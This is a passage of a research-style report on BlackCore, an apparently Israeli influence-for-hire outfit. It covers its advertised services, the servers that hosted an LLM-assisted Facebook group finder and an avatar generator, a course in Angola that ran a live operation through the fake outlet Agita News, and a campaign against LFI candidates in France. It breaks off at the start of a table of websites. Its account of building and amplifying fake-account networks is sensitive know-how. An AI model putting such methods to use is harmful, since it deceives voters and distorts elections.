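# BlackCore and Citizen Lab's Research on Its Influence Operations for Hire

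## BlackCore, its investigators and how the operations came to light

An Israeli outfit used the name BlackCore to offer covert online influence campaigns to governments and political campaigns in 2025 and 2026. French investigators link it to a smear campaign against three left-wing candidates in France's municipal elections of March 2026, and to fake accounts aimed at audiences in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York. In September 2026, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto added a detailed case from Angola. Its *Research Note* (2026) describes a course for government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation.

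An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments have long run such operations themselves. BlackCore offered them as a commercial service, a business known as influence-for-hire.

### How BlackCore presented itself

On its website and LinkedIn page, BlackCore called itself an "elite influence, cyber, and technology company" made for information warfare. It promised governments and political campaigns "cutting-edge strategies, advanced tools, and robust security to shape narratives." *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*, a Reuters investigation by Stargardter and Satter (2026), quotes both statements. *BlackCore*, a joint inquiry by Guiton and Benjakob (2026) for the French daily Libération and the Israeli daily Haaretz, reports that the website claimed more than fifteen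 years of experience.

The website was much newer than that. Viginum, the French state service that watches for foreign manipulation of online debate, traced its domain registration to 22 August 2025. The LinkedIn page carried a single post, from October 2025, with 32 reactions that Viginum's analysts judged to be from a network of fake accounts. BlackCore's one public advertisement therefore seems to have been promoted with the same methods the company was selling.

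Nobody has found a registered company behind the name. Viginum could not verify BlackCore's legal status, saw no sign of it in the Israeli company register, and at one point calls it a "pseudo-company". Stargardter and Satter also searched Israeli corporate records and found nothing, and they could not establish who ran BlackCore or where it was based. Israel's Foreign Ministry told them it was not aware of the firm. The Citizen Lab calls BlackCore a company, as BlackCore did, but the word describes how it did business and does not identify who was behind it.

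The website lasted about nine months. BlackCore never answered the messages that Reuters sent through its contact form and LinkedIn page, and both were offline by the time Reuters published its story on 13 May 2026. Stargardter writes in a later report that BlackCore scrubbed its online presence after those enquiries. Viginum dates the removal slightly later, after the May press articles. Both accounts may be right, since BlackCore had several subdomains besides its front page and the Internet Archive captured one of them on 13 May. Viginum's analysts cite archived copies of these pages.

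### What influence-for-hire is, and what it is not

In an influence operation for hire, the client commissions or pays for the operation, and the operator runs it. This distinction is important to much of the BlackCore affair. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said in June 2026 that technical work had led his service to BlackCore as the operator of the French campaign. Stargardter reported that he also said the work had not identified a sponsor, "if indeed they exist".

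An operator's basic tool is the avatar, a fake social media profile presented as a real person. Avatars post, comment, join Facebook groups and share one another's material. They also supply artificial amplification, meaning likes, comments, shares or followers that fake or automated accounts produce to make content look popular. The operator hopes that real people will believe the content is popular and that the platforms' ranking systems will show it to more of them as a result. Organic reach is the views and reactions that come from real users. An operation can have a lot of amplification and hardly any organic reach. Viginum judged that this happened in the French campaign, whose operators made many attempts at amplification but gained little visibility.

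State propaganda usually comes from a government's own broadcasters, officials and agencies, often under their own names. In influence-for-hire, someone else does the work, and both the operator and the client, which may be a government, are meant to stay hidden from the public. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, as in two earlier investigations listed on the Citizen Lab's *influence operation* topic page. In February 2024, the lab concluded that a public relations firm in China was behind at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries and spread pro-Beijing disinformation. It saw the case as confirming that private firms play a growing role in influence operations and that the Chinese government is inclined to use them. In October 2025, it examined an operation on the Israeli side of the Israel-Iran conflict and thought the operator was most likely an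 Israeli government body or a private subcontractor working closely with one.

Influence-for-hire differs from ordinary political consulting because it is concealed. Political consultants are also paid to change people's minds, and they advise on messages, polling and advertising, but the candidate's name is usually on the result. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, made a similar distinction in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*. Asked about Donald Trump's supporters weighing in on European elections, she said their movement has such reach that it does not need artificial or hidden means. She would call that influence rather than interference, and it falls outside her service's remit, whatever problems it raises for elections.

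The same firm can offer both campaign strategy and covert influence operations, so a client looking for a strategist may find covert services on offer too. Forbidden Stories, a journalism consortium, investigated Percepto, an Israeli influence firm. According to Percepto's website, one of its figures had taken part in roughly 100 political campaigns. In October and November 2022, reporters posing as potential clients attended four meetings with people from the firm. At one meeting they heard about a campaign against the International Committee of the Red Cross in Burkina Faso, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

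In hacking for hire, a client pays a hacker to break into somebody's email or phone and take what is there. An influence operation works by publishing and needs no break-in, although stolen messages make good campaign material. The Citizen Lab files its BlackCore note under both topics, but in the note it sets out to explain how BlackCore built fake profiles and amplified content.

Not every seller depends on avatars. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026), writing about African elections, describe coordinated networks of paid influencers who manufacture political sentiment at scale, in a market driven by economic necessity. Dhiver worries about the growing number of intermediaries and private companies that sell influence online. She also worries about people who spread sensational political content simply to earn money from advertising, the platforms' payments to creators or the resale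 of accounts. These people have no client and may have no political aim, but what they do often meets all the French criteria for interference.

### The investigators and what each could see

The Citizen Lab works from public traces, such as when a domain was registered, which sites share a server, what an archived page used to show and how a set of profiles behaves over time. Its attribution of the 123 websites, for example, rested on links between the network's infrastructure and the official website of the Chinese firm. The great merit of such evidence is that other people can check it. It is good for showing that two things are connected, but much weaker for identifying who operated the sites or profiles, and weaker still for identifying who paid.

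Viginum uses the same sort of material under a state mandate. France created the service in 2021 within the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister. According to Vie publique, the French government's information site, an ethics and scientific committee receives every analysis the service produces and publishes a yearly report. A dossier on foreign interference in Confrontations (2024) explained that during elections Viginum's analysts pass what they find to the authorities responsible for the vote, and that they work only from content anyone can reach on platforms and websites. They therefore do not use intercepts or bank records, and Dhiver attributed the lack of a named client to the limits of open-source methods.

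Viginum also cannot order a platform to remove anything. Its staff flag fake accounts that break the platform's terms of use, and the platform decides whether to suspend them. Dhiver said this arrangement worked particularly well during the municipal elections.

What the mandate does give Viginum is a legal category to test its findings against. Foreign digital interference is the French official term for manipulative online campaigns that involve a foreign actor and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. The test has four parts:

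- the content is plainly inaccurate or misleading;
- its spread, actual or intended, is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate;
- a foreign actor is involved, directly or indirectly;
- the campaign is liable to harm the fundamental interests of the nation, for instance by distorting what citizens know before a vote.

None of the four parts requires the analysts to name a culprit. A foreign actor has to be involved, but Viginum can establish that from signs such as Hebrew characters in a website's image files without knowing whose files they are.

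Viginum groups the activity it finds into what the Social Science Research Council's short English notice, *VIGINUM Technical Report*, translates as an "information manipulation set". The Académie de Grenoble reproduces a definition of such a set as the behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that an actor or group uses. Viginum gave the name Rokh Solis to the set of accounts, websites and methods used against candidates in the March 2026 municipal elections. The name refers to a pattern of activity, not an organisation, so saying that BlackCore ran Rokh Solis requires attribution, which is a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who ran or ordered an operation. Viginum's technical report uses the word "probably" for the link to an Israeli company, and Dhiver said only that Rokh Solis might share characteristics with BlackCore's activity.

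Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has data about profiles that the other two lack, such as the connections a profile logs in from, the other accounts that share them and the payments for its advertisements. Its threat investigators look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Reuters had obtained BlackCore documents about an operation for an African government, and in May 2026 it asked Meta about the operation. Meta replied that the network behind it was tied to the French campaign, that the activity originated in Israel and that it had removed the accounts. Viginum's analysts needed several pages of shared "likes", renamed profiles and server records to argue for a similar connection between France and Angola. But outsiders cannot inspect Meta's data, so they have to take such a finding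 largely on trust. Meta also has little view of what happens on X or TikTok, and in May it did not name a culprit.

A source gave documents to the journalists Stargardter and Satter on condition that they withhold certain details. None of the three institutions has reported having such a source. The documents were undated, and in them BlackCore claimed credit for its own work, so they are good evidence of what it told people it had done but weaker evidence of what it achieved.

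### The order of disclosure

Le Monde was the first to expose part of the campaign against candidates of La France Insoumise (France Unbowed, or LFI), a hard-left party, on 9 March 2026, six days before the first round of voting. A day later, AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026) reported confirmation from a government agency and a security source. Early reports mentioned two targets, the candidates in Marseille and Toulouse; the third, in Roubaix, came to light later. Publication hindered the investigators. According to Viginum, most of the avatars at the centre of the operation disappeared soon after Le Monde's article, and its analysts limited their close study of the Facebook comments to the three main pages.

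The satirical and investigative weekly Le Canard enchaîné then reported that the authorities suspected an Israeli firm, without naming it. On 13 May, Stargardter and Satter of Reuters named it as BlackCore. Three sources told them that French authorities were examining whether the firm had carried out at least part of the campaign, and two of those sources also knew of work in Africa. The Reuters reporters also learned that Google and TikTok had each detected parts of the French operation while policing their own services. Libération published its first investigation on 14 May, and Haaretz published its first on 18 May. Their reporters had traced BlackCore's web infrastructure to a server in Britain and to login pages for what looked like influence tools.

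The French government published its own findings on 11 June. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu held a press conference with Brillant, who said that the methods seen in France also appeared to have been used in Angola, Togo, the Scottish elections and New York's 2025 municipal election. Viginum released two reports that day. One reviewed the municipal elections as a whole and identified four cases of foreign digital interference, two by known pro-Russian operations and two by new operations, including Rokh Solis. The other, a technical study of Rokh Solis alone, contains most of the published evidence on the French campaign. The same day, Guiton and Benjakob described a sham charity for Palestinians whose website had shared a mail server with a domain tied to BlackCore's infrastructure.

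Meta published its account of the network on 27 August. The Citizen Lab's note, by Alberto Fittarelli, John Scott-Railton and Maia Scott, came last, on 17 September, and is part of the laboratory's broader research on the influence-for-hire industry. By then the French campaign was well documented. Viginum had also noticed a page on BlackCore's domain that referred to training for the Angolan government in February 2026, and its analysts had inferred that BlackCore dealt directly with that government. Fittarelli and his colleagues identified the course as a separate BlackCore campaign that trained government employees and included a supervised operation. They also examined BlackCore's business, including how it marketed itself and reported results to its clients.

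## What BlackCore advertised and the tools found on its servers

BlackCore sold influence operations as a package that included building a network of fake accounts, writing posts and measuring the response. Investigators have reconstructed the offer from archived copies of its website, and they have found software on related servers that would have been useful for carrying it out. They have also seen fake accounts doing many of the things BlackCore advertised, but it is much harder to show that those accounts used that software.

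### The service on offer

BlackCore's website had several subdomains, or sections with their own addresses. One held a demonstration page that explained BlackCore's strategy to prospective clients. Viginum describes this page in its June 2026 study of Rokh Solis. Two other subdomains had names that suggest sales proposals and a full report of results, and another concerned the course in Angola. *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the Citizen Lab's findings for a Russian security news site and lists more of the services BlackCore advertised.

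The package started with avatars for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and content for them to publish. Hardly anyone sees a new avatar's posts, so BlackCore's solution was to place avatars in existing communities, especially Facebook groups, which already have an audience. It also claimed it could send personal messages in bulk, which can reach people who never look at such groups.

BlackCore next promised artificial amplification, in which it would fill the platforms with coordinated messages and, in Antipov's paraphrase, dominate the discussion. It also promised organic reach among real users, which was what the client was really paying for. BlackCore also offered to suppress narratives that the client disliked. By Antipov's account it would do this with specially prepared content, so "suppression" seems to have meant drowning out other people's posts rather than getting them removed.

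Finally, the client received a report on how well the operation had performed. In the Angolan case, the Citizen Lab worked from a spreadsheet of posts and avatars. The operator who produces the fake reactions also counts the total, so the client cannot tell how many real people responded unless the report separates artificial amplification from organic reach.

Antipov argues that BlackCore stood out for this packaging rather than for any one technique, since all of its techniques were already well known. That seems right, because a government office with no technical staff could buy an operation much as it buys advertising.

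### How many avatars BlackCore claimed

Published accounts give three different figures for the size of the network. Viginum's analysts report that the demonstration page showed a total of 1,600 avatars across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Antipov writes in one passage that BlackCore promised hundreds of avatars for those platforms, and in another that it claimed to control several thousand fake accounts.

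The first two figures are easy to reconcile. 1,600 avatars across three platforms average about 530 on each, so a page that listed the platforms separately could give rise to both "hundreds" and 1,600. Antipov's "several thousand" does not fit. BlackCore may have given a higher number on another page, Antipov may have rounded up, or the figure might include throwaway accounts that only like and follow. Antipov does not say where on the site the figure appeared, whereas Viginum identifies the page and cites an archived copy, so 1,600 is the best available figure for what BlackCore claimed.

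Nobody has confirmed BlackCore's claim that it had 1,600 avatars. Viginum counted 39 Facebook accounts that helped to spread the French material through groups and 48 that targeted Angola, but these are minimum figures. At least 20 of the 39 had already disappeared when Viginum published its list, and its analysts think matching accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok had gone too. They also found hundreds of other accounts that did little except like, follow or comment. The claim is therefore plausible if BlackCore counted every account it could use.

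A large number of accounts is also less impressive than it sounds, because it can include short-lived accounts that are no use for building trust in a Facebook group over several months. On 5 March 2026, one of the French campaign's accounts on X had 416 followers, 403 of which dated from the previous day. Three days later it had 13 followers, probably because X had suspended the rest.

A convincing avatar takes more work. Benjakob, the Haaretz reporter, considers fake people, rather than false stories, the industry's core product. According to Indicator's *How a Haaretz reporter infiltrates companies offering disinformation as a service*, these avatars use real identifiers: phone numbers verified by text message, internet addresses in the right country and working email accounts. A seller who counts day-old followers along with these avatars can advertise a network much larger than its set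 of convincing avatars.

### The software on the related servers

Investigators found the software through BlackCore's proposals page. BlackCore had kept that page on the British server that Guiton and Benjakob traced, which was run by the Finnish hosting company UpCloud. Over the previous year, the same server had hosted two other domains with no obvious connection to BlackCore's name. Under these domains, Viginum found a long list of subdomains that seemed to serve only as entry points to tools for artificial amplification. It describes what two of these tools do.

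One tool searches for Facebook groups. The operator types in a query, a language model turns it into the most relevant keywords, and the software automatically uses them to look for the main groups on the subject. This would save an operator a lot of time in an unfamiliar country, where the hard part is knowing which local names and slogans to search for. The tool as Viginum describes it only finds groups, and getting an avatar into them is a separate step.

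The other tool is an "avatar data generator". Its name suggests that it produces the details for fake profiles, while Viginum describes it more broadly as probably an application for managing avatars. The evidence is thinner than for the search tool, because Viginum published an image of that tool's interface but relied on subdomain names and a login page's title for the generator. The title credited the generator to Galacticos AI, a company in Tel Aviv. Another copy was on a development site under a different company's domain.

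It is unclear whether either tool was finished. The login pages that Guiton and Benjakob found were still under construction. Representatives of Galacticos told them that the domain with the group-search tool belonged to a product in development that was unusable and had never been in operation. They said the company had never owned or used the other domain, and they denied any link to BlackCore. *'Attack on our democracy'* (Ertel, 2026) reports that executives of a second Tel Aviv technology company, whose traces appeared in the investigation, also denied any link to BlackCore.

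Some technical evidence supports the claim that the product was unfinished. Viginum could read part of the server's configuration, and the database listed there had "staging" in its name, the usual term for a version that developers test before release. But the same configuration shows that the two domains belonged to one system. The database and the back end, the part of the software users do not see, were on the domain that Galacticos said it had never used, and the back end was set to accept requests from the domain the company acknowledged.

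None of this proves that BlackCore owned the tools. The configuration links the two domains to each other, but the main evidence linking them to BlackCore is the shared server. A server can change hands, and several customers can use the same one. Still, BlackCore sold avatars and group infiltration, so it would be quite a coincidence if an avatar generator and a group finder on the same server had nothing to do with its business.

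### What investigators saw in use

The best evidence that someone was testing automation is a Facebook page called "AAA Number 2", which Viginum found. The page was created in May 2024 and seemed to exist only for tests. Between 24 September and 30 October 2024, its posts consisted of the name of an action and a date, such as "react 1 30-10". Presumably an operator would publish a post, instruct a set of fake accounts to react to it and then check whether they had done so. The posts stopped for about a year, then similar ones appeared between 12 and 30 October 2025.

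On 13 October, one day into the second series, 39 accounts with apparently Vietnamese profiles commented under a post by a deputy of the far-right National Rally. The comments all appeared within fourteen minutes and were part of an effort to spread links to a website for a fake Islamist group. Eight of the accounts also republished the same item on their own profiles that day. Viginum's analysts think this may have been part of the automation tests. If so, the operators were using the same accounts for tests and a live operation.

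The first posts on the test page also appeared almost eleven months before anyone registered the BlackCore domain. Either the operators were active before they adopted the name, or they acquired the page from someone who was. In the first case, BlackCore would have some of the experience it claimed, but much less than fifteen years.

This table compares the stages BlackCore advertised with the software and activity that investigators have described. The activity includes operations that Viginum attributes to Rokh Solis, so its connection to BlackCore is only probable.

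| Advertised stage | Software found | Activity seen |
|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles | Avatar data generator, known from login pages | Avatars with AI-generated photos and common local names; older accounts with new names |
| Content | None described | Websites, posts, videos and AI-generated images |
| Entry into online groups | Group-search tool | Many avatars joining the same Facebook groups, often on the same day |
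| Mass private messages | None described | WhatsApp messages to several National Rally deputies and staff |
| Artificial amplification | Many login pages that Viginum associates with it | Batches of likes, followers and comments, some of them AI-written |
| Drawing in real users | None described | High view and reaction counts in Angola; low visibility in France |
| Suppressing rival narratives | None described | Fake accounts commenting under politicians' own posts |
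| Results report | None described | A spreadsheet from the Angolan course |

The advertisement, the software and the activity match most closely at the stage of joining groups. On 7 September 2025, 23 of the 39 Facebook accounts in the French set joined the same group for right-wing activists, and 20 of them joined each of two other political groups. Accounts from the set made some stranger choices on 1 January 2026, when they joined groups for Christians in Burkina Faso, people interested in the history of a town near Paris and people learning to play the keyboard. These choices could have come from an automated keyword search with little human checking or from an operator who wanted the avatars to look like people with ordinary interests, but nothing published shows which.

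The evidence for fake profiles is also ambiguous. The French avatars included Claire, Elise and Etienne Martin, and Sophie and Luc Dupont. Software could easily generate names like these, but so could a person with a list of common French surnames. Most accounts in a related group on X changed their usernames in August 2025, the month the BlackCore domain appeared, and several of them dated from 2012 to 2015. Software could give these older accounts new names and life stories, but the operators must have got the accounts themselves from somewhere else. Viginum thinks they probably bought at least one of their Facebook pages.

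Among the services BlackCore advertised, the evidence is weakest for mass private messaging. In October 2025, several National Rally deputies and members of their staff received threatening WhatsApp messages on their personal phones from a British number. The messages announced, in similar wording, the return of the same Islamist group that the fake website claimed to represent, which is a good reason to connect them to the operation. But targeted messages to a few people in politics are much easier to arrange than mass messaging.

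### Why a seller might exaggerate

A client can check little of what it is told about a covert service. It cannot ask previous clients for public references, and it cannot complain openly about a disappointing operation without revealing that it ordered one. BlackCore had already shown that it was willing to inflate its image, with its claim of fifteen years' experience and the apparently fake reactions to its LinkedIn post.

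Demonstrations do not solve the problem, because a seller can show something small and real and then claim something much larger. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* gives an example from Team Jorge, an Israeli group that sold hacking and disinformation. Weeks before William Ruto won Kenya's presidency in 2022, one of its members showed that he could read the private chats of Ruto's digital strategist. He also sent the message "11" from the strategist's account, which proved that he controlled it. The demonstration did not prove Team Jorge's claim that it had also sent false messages to military commanders and government ministers.

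Even exposure can help a company sell influence campaigns. The Israeli think tank JISS doubts that Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, has much power to shape politics, but the Russian companies that run it present Western legal action and hostile press coverage as an admission that it works and a reason for the Kremlin to spend more. BlackCore took its pages down and did not publicly use its exposure as a selling point, but outsiders don't know what it told its clients.

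## Angola: a course for government employees that ran a live operation

In Angola, the Citizen Lab could compare BlackCore's records with actual Facebook pages and profiles. The records describe a training course in which government employees learned to run an influence operation and then launched one under supervision. BlackCore seems to have been teaching a client's own staff.

The Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola, or MPLA, has governed the country since independence from Portugal in 1975. President João Lourenço was also the party's leader when the course took place. The next general election is due in 2027.

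### What the course taught

The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, according to Antipov's summary of the note. It therefore ran until at least 27 April, about two weeks before Reuters named BlackCore. Zazoom's *Ecco come un’azienda israeliana di marketing insegna ai governi a disinformare* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an article from the Italian outlet InsideOver, gives the length as at least three months. Both accounts draw on the same note, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

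The page that Viginum found on BlackCore's domain dated the training to February 2026. All of February falls within the dates Antipov gives, and the page may have concerned only one part of the programme. Four of the websites used against French candidates appeared between 9 and 19 February, so if BlackCore was behind both the training and the websites, it was teaching in Angola and interfering in a French election in the same weeks.

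According to Antipov, the course was about digital communications. The employees studied storytelling, copywriting, social media and "traffic management", which in online marketing usually means bringing visitors to a page through advertisements, links and search results. None of these subjects is covert, and any government press office might send its staff on such a course.

In the practical part, however, the trainees launched real campaigns using an invented news outlet and fake people, then reviewed the results. The article on Zazoom describes the purpose as building artificial narratives favourable to the government, creating false profiles and artificially increasing the spread of content. A flattering article about a new hospital is ordinary publicity when a ministry publishes it under its own name, but not when a fake news page publishes it and fake citizens recommend it.

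Antipov says only that the trainees were employees of state bodies. He does not name a ministry or give a class size, so it is hard to judge how serious the programme was. Five press officers experimenting with one Facebook page would be much less serious than fifty people from a security service.

A course also differs from the ready-made operations BlackCore advertised. A government has to keep paying for an operation it buys, but trained employees can carry on after the contractor leaves. They also know the language, the local quarrels and which public figures people trust, which an outside operator may not, and they are less likely to make the mistakes that expose foreign operators. Nobody has shown that the trainees continued after the course ended, so the InsideOver article goes beyond the evidence when it says the result was a squad of disinformers inside the government.

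### Agita News and the "FB Activity" spreadsheet

The live operation centred on Agita News, a Facebook page for a fictitious news outlet. *Agita* means roughly "stirs up" in Portuguese. Antipov calls the outlet one of the central elements of the programme.

The page published an item, and avatars then shared it, partly through Facebook groups. A reader in one of these groups would see what looked like a fellow Angolan sharing a story from a local news page, with no sign that government employees or a foreign contractor were involved.

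The Citizen Lab considers some of the avatars' faces probably AI-generated. Operators used to steal photographs of real people, which anyone suspicious could trace with an image search. A generated face has no original photograph to find, so investigators usually have to judge it by its appearance and the rest of the profile, and they can rarely be certain.

BlackCore's records included a spreadsheet called "FB Activity". As Antipov describes it, the spreadsheet held:

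- the dates of posts;
- links to them;
- the pages involved;
- the groups in which to spread them further;
- the names of the personas, or avatars, associated with each entry.

He fairly compares this to the way a company monitors an ordinary advertising campaign. A supervisor could see from one row what had gone out, where it should go next and which avatar was involved. The table would also have been useful in class, when the trainees went over their results.

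The spreadsheet was useful to the researchers for much the same reason. It listed the news page, the groups and the people sharing the page's stories in one place, and a covert operation works only if outsiders don't see the connection between them.

### How the researchers checked the records

This document is not proof by itself, since BlackCore had reason to exaggerate and could easily have invented a list of posts. But it gives a link, a date and a profile name for each post, which makes it easy to check whether the posts and profiles exist.

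The Citizen Lab compared BlackCore's internal report on the programme with online accounts, pages and other traces. The spreadsheet listed five personas. Antipov reports that the researchers confirmed with high confidence that two of them were fake.

Only two of the five were confirmed, but the other three could still be fake. An operator may have deleted or renamed a profile before anyone looked for it. A common Portuguese name can also match hundreds of genuine Facebook users, with no way to pick out the right one. It's even possible that one of the five was a real person posting under their own name. Antipov does not say which of these applied.

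Only two personas were confirmed, but together with the existence of Agita News, they show that the records described an operation that really ran. BlackCore could easily have invented a spreadsheet, but faking the rest would have required building the page, creating the profiles and publishing the posts, which amounts to running the operation.

The check is much weaker evidence of who ran Agita News. BlackCore's own staff could have run it and described it as the students' work, or done most of it while a few officials watched. The Facebook posts would look the same in each case. The archived page that Viginum found is a separate sign that BlackCore had planned or provided training for the Angolan government, but it is still BlackCore's own account of what it was doing.

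The Citizen Lab judged that the programme described in the report was very likely real, which seems about right. The live operation is well supported, and it is reasonable to infer from the seller's own documents that government employees took part in it.

### How many of the reactions were real

Antipov writes that one Agita News post got nearly 200,000 views and that some of the deceptive posts got around 20,000 reactions each, with a few later approaching 50,000. By comparison, some posts in the French campaign got no reactions.

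BlackCore's avatars could not have produced these numbers alone, because a Facebook account can leave only one reaction on a post. BlackCore claimed 1,600 avatars across three platforms. Even if all of them had been on Facebook and reacted to the same post, they would have supplied 8% of 20,000 reactions or about 3% of 50,000. The 48 accounts that Viginum found would have supplied less than 1% of either total.

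So at least nine in ten of the reactions on such a post came from somewhere else. They may have come from real Angolans who saw the post in a group or through a paid advertisement. They may also have come from a "like farm", a business that sells reactions in bulk from throwaway accounts, which BlackCore might not have counted among its avatars. In the French campaign, about 500 Facebook pages, many with no followers, liked the first post on a new page within a day. The operators could therefore get hundreds of fake reactions quickly, but tens of thousands would take a much bigger supply.

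The ratio of reactions to views would be a useful clue to artificial amplification, because most people scroll past most posts without reacting. Antipov does not say whether the view and reaction figures belong to the same posts, so the ratios here are only hypothetical. If the post with nearly 200,000 views had 20,000 reactions, about one view in ten led to a reaction, which is suspiciously high for a news item. With 50,000 reactions, the ratio would be about one in four, which is hard to believe without artificial amplification.

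The later rise towards 50,000 is also ambiguous, because real readers might have kept finding the posts or someone might have kept buying reactions. Views are no easier to interpret, since one person can account for several and a view doesn't mean that anyone read or believed the text.

The share of real users is therefore unknown. Some organic reach is plausible, since the posts went into active groups and the trainees presumably knew their audience. However, the course ended with a review of results, and high numbers would have made both teacher and students look better. Meta could probably settle the question with its data on logins and advertising payments.

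### The 48 accounts that promoted the MPLA

Viginum's analysts found the Angolan operation by following fake accounts from the French campaign. They identified 48 Facebook accounts that were still active when they published their study in June 2026. The accounts had AI-generated photographs and common Portuguese names, such as Maria Sousa and Paulo Carvalho. They republished the same material and liked and commented on the same posts. Viginum matched only four of them to Instagram accounts, so the network was mainly on Facebook.

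The accounts amplified material from the Angolan government and posts promoting the MPLA. Some left comments under official government announcements, and several were in French. Viginum thinks this may have been a translation error. An Angolan supporter of the MPLA would have little reason to address the government in French, but an operator with avatars in both Angola and France could easily choose the wrong language. A few accounts also exchanged likes with avatars from the French set or had previously used French names.

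They joined at least 19 Facebook groups, which Viginum lists with dates. The dates show that the network existed long before the course began.

| When accounts joined | Groups | Timing relative to the course |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May to 3 June 2025 | General groups about Angola and its politics, and one for public complaints | Over seven months before |
| 26 August to 27 September 2025 | A general Angolan group, one about beautiful Angolan women and a Russian-language self-help group | About four to five months before |
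| 2 to 29 November 2025 | Four MPLA groups, and others for lawyers, Angolans abroad and supporters of an opposition politician | About two months before |
| 12 to 14 December 2025 | Two general groups and an MPLA group for Viana, near the capital | Over a month before |
| 5 January 2026 | A group about African history | Two weeks before |
| 24 to 26 January 2026 | Three MPLA groups and three general or diaspora groups | Days after it began |
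| 1 to 12 February 2026 | A general group and the Viana MPLA group | Second to fourth weeks |

Viginum gives 31 May and 3 June 2024 as the dates for another group, for accountants. The year is probably a mistake, since accounts from the network joined a different group on the same days in 2025.

The name of one MPLA group translates as "MPLA heads for 2027 and victory is certain". Accounts joined it on six days in November and two in January, which suggests an interest in the coming election. Most members presumably support the party already, so the groups may have been less useful for winning votes than for finding real people who would like and share favourable posts. Joining them would also give an avatar a believable history before it appeared anywhere less friendly to the party.

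The opposition group seems to fit that second purpose. It backed Abel Chivukuvuku for president in 2027, and an account from the network joined it on 8 November. The account could have been used to read what his supporters were saying or to argue with them, but Viginum does not report what the account did.

The trainees cannot have built this network from scratch, because it was active months before their first lesson and before anyone registered BlackCore's domain in August 2025. The burst of group joining on 24 to 26 January began five days after the course did, so it could have been a class exercise or an instructor preparing accounts for one. But the same accounts had joined groups in similar bursts in November, when there was no course, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

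It is also unclear how far the 48 accounts overlap with the operation in the course. Viginum's study does not mention Agita News, and Antipov does not name the two confirmed personas. Viginum hypothesizes that the network is linked to BlackCore's dealings with the government, and supports this with connections between websites and servers. Through those connections, Viginum found a Facebook page, "Politizando Angola", that had joined the same groups as the 48 accounts.

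If the hypothesis is right, BlackCore or the people behind it were promoting the Angolan government well before they trained its employees. The dates alone are consistent with three explanations. The course might have been the second stage of an existing contract, it might have been a new sale to a client that had liked the first results, or the operators might have started promoting the government without a contract to show what they could do.

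### Mind Force and earlier fake supporters

Before BlackCore, investigators had connected another Israeli firm, the marketing company Mind Force, to pro-government accounts in Angola. These accounts belonged to a network that Meta had suspended for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In June 2022, Meta gave researchers at Stanford University part of its data on the network. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Mind Farce* describes the network, which had 259 Facebook profiles, 42 pages, nine groups and 107 Instagram accounts, divided into Palestinian, Angolan and Nigerian clusters.

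The Angolan cluster praised the MPLA and criticised UNITA, the main opposition party. It also promoted Angola's culture and economic prospects to English speakers, and copied some material from established Angolan news outlets. The Stanford Internet Observatory found a LinkedIn profile whose owner claimed to work for Mind Force and listed the job "Campaign Manager to Angolan Government". Its researchers said that links between a government and a contractor are rarely so visible.

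A LinkedIn job title is self-reported and doesn't show that the government signed a contract. As with BlackCore's page about the training course, the clearest evidence of an Angolan client comes from the contractor's side. Viginum cites the Mind Force case as a precedent but does not connect the two firms. The 2022 cluster addressed foreigners at least part of the time, whereas the 48 accounts in the later network focused mostly on Angolan groups.

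Fake supporters may also have been common in Angola without any Israeli contractor. Truth Africa's *Who is Maria Alberto, and her ghost army of digital sockpuppets?* describes an invented young influencer who, on 18 March 2025, praised Angola's peace efforts in the Democratic Republic of Congo in a comment under a post by the presidency. The article calls such identities a core tactic of the Angolan government, but it is weak evidence because it attributes this to unspecified "different sources". It does not link the persona to BlackCore, but it is a reason not to assume that every fake MPLA supporter on Facebook belonged to the same network.

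### What nobody has confirmed, and Angola's response

According to Antipov, the Citizen Lab acknowledges that it could not independently identify anyone who worked for BlackCore or took part in the Angolan programme. It also could not directly confirm that the training happened. It tried to reach BlackCore before publishing but failed.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of testimony from the trainees. A participant could say who sent the employees on the course, who wrote the posts and whether the work continued afterwards. An invoice or contract would help establish who sent them, and would also show whether the client was a ministry, the presidency or the party. The content of the posts can't show whether the government or the MPLA was paying, because the MPLA runs the government and material that praises one usually helps the other.

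Angola's government did not immediately answer a request for comment in June 2026, after Viginum had named the country among the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. The Citizen Lab published its findings about the course three months later, and no Angolan reply to them appears to have been published.

Angolan authorities have treated foreign influence over the 2027 election as a serious crime in other cases. In July, allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reported that two Russian citizens had received prison sentences of eight and eleven years for offences including espionage and terrorism. They had officially come to open a cultural centre, but prosecutors accused them of trying to sway the vote. Police arrested them in August 2025, so their case was still open when the BlackCore course began.

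A month after the sentences, the research group Intelwatch argued that the government was using talk of terrorism and foreign interference to justify more surveillance and discourage protest before the election. Executive Digest reported the group's findings in *Angola usa narrativa antiterrorista para aumentar vigilância* (2026). If the Citizen Lab is right about the course, a foreign company was teaching state employees covert influence during the same period.

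## France: the campaign against three candidates in the 2026 municipal elections

In February 2026, during the first weeks of the course in Angola, websites and social media pages attacking La France Insoumise (LFI) began to appear in France. They mainly targeted three LFI members of parliament running for mayor in the elections of 15 and 22 March: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Viginum studied the campaign, known as Rokh Solis, and found that much of the activity was fake and that it reached very few people.

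### Four websites in eleven days

The operators registered four websites between 9 and 19 February, the last of them 24 days before the first round.

| Website | Registered | Target | How the operators presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Le Blog de Sophie" | 9 February | Delogu | The blog of a woman who had worked with him |
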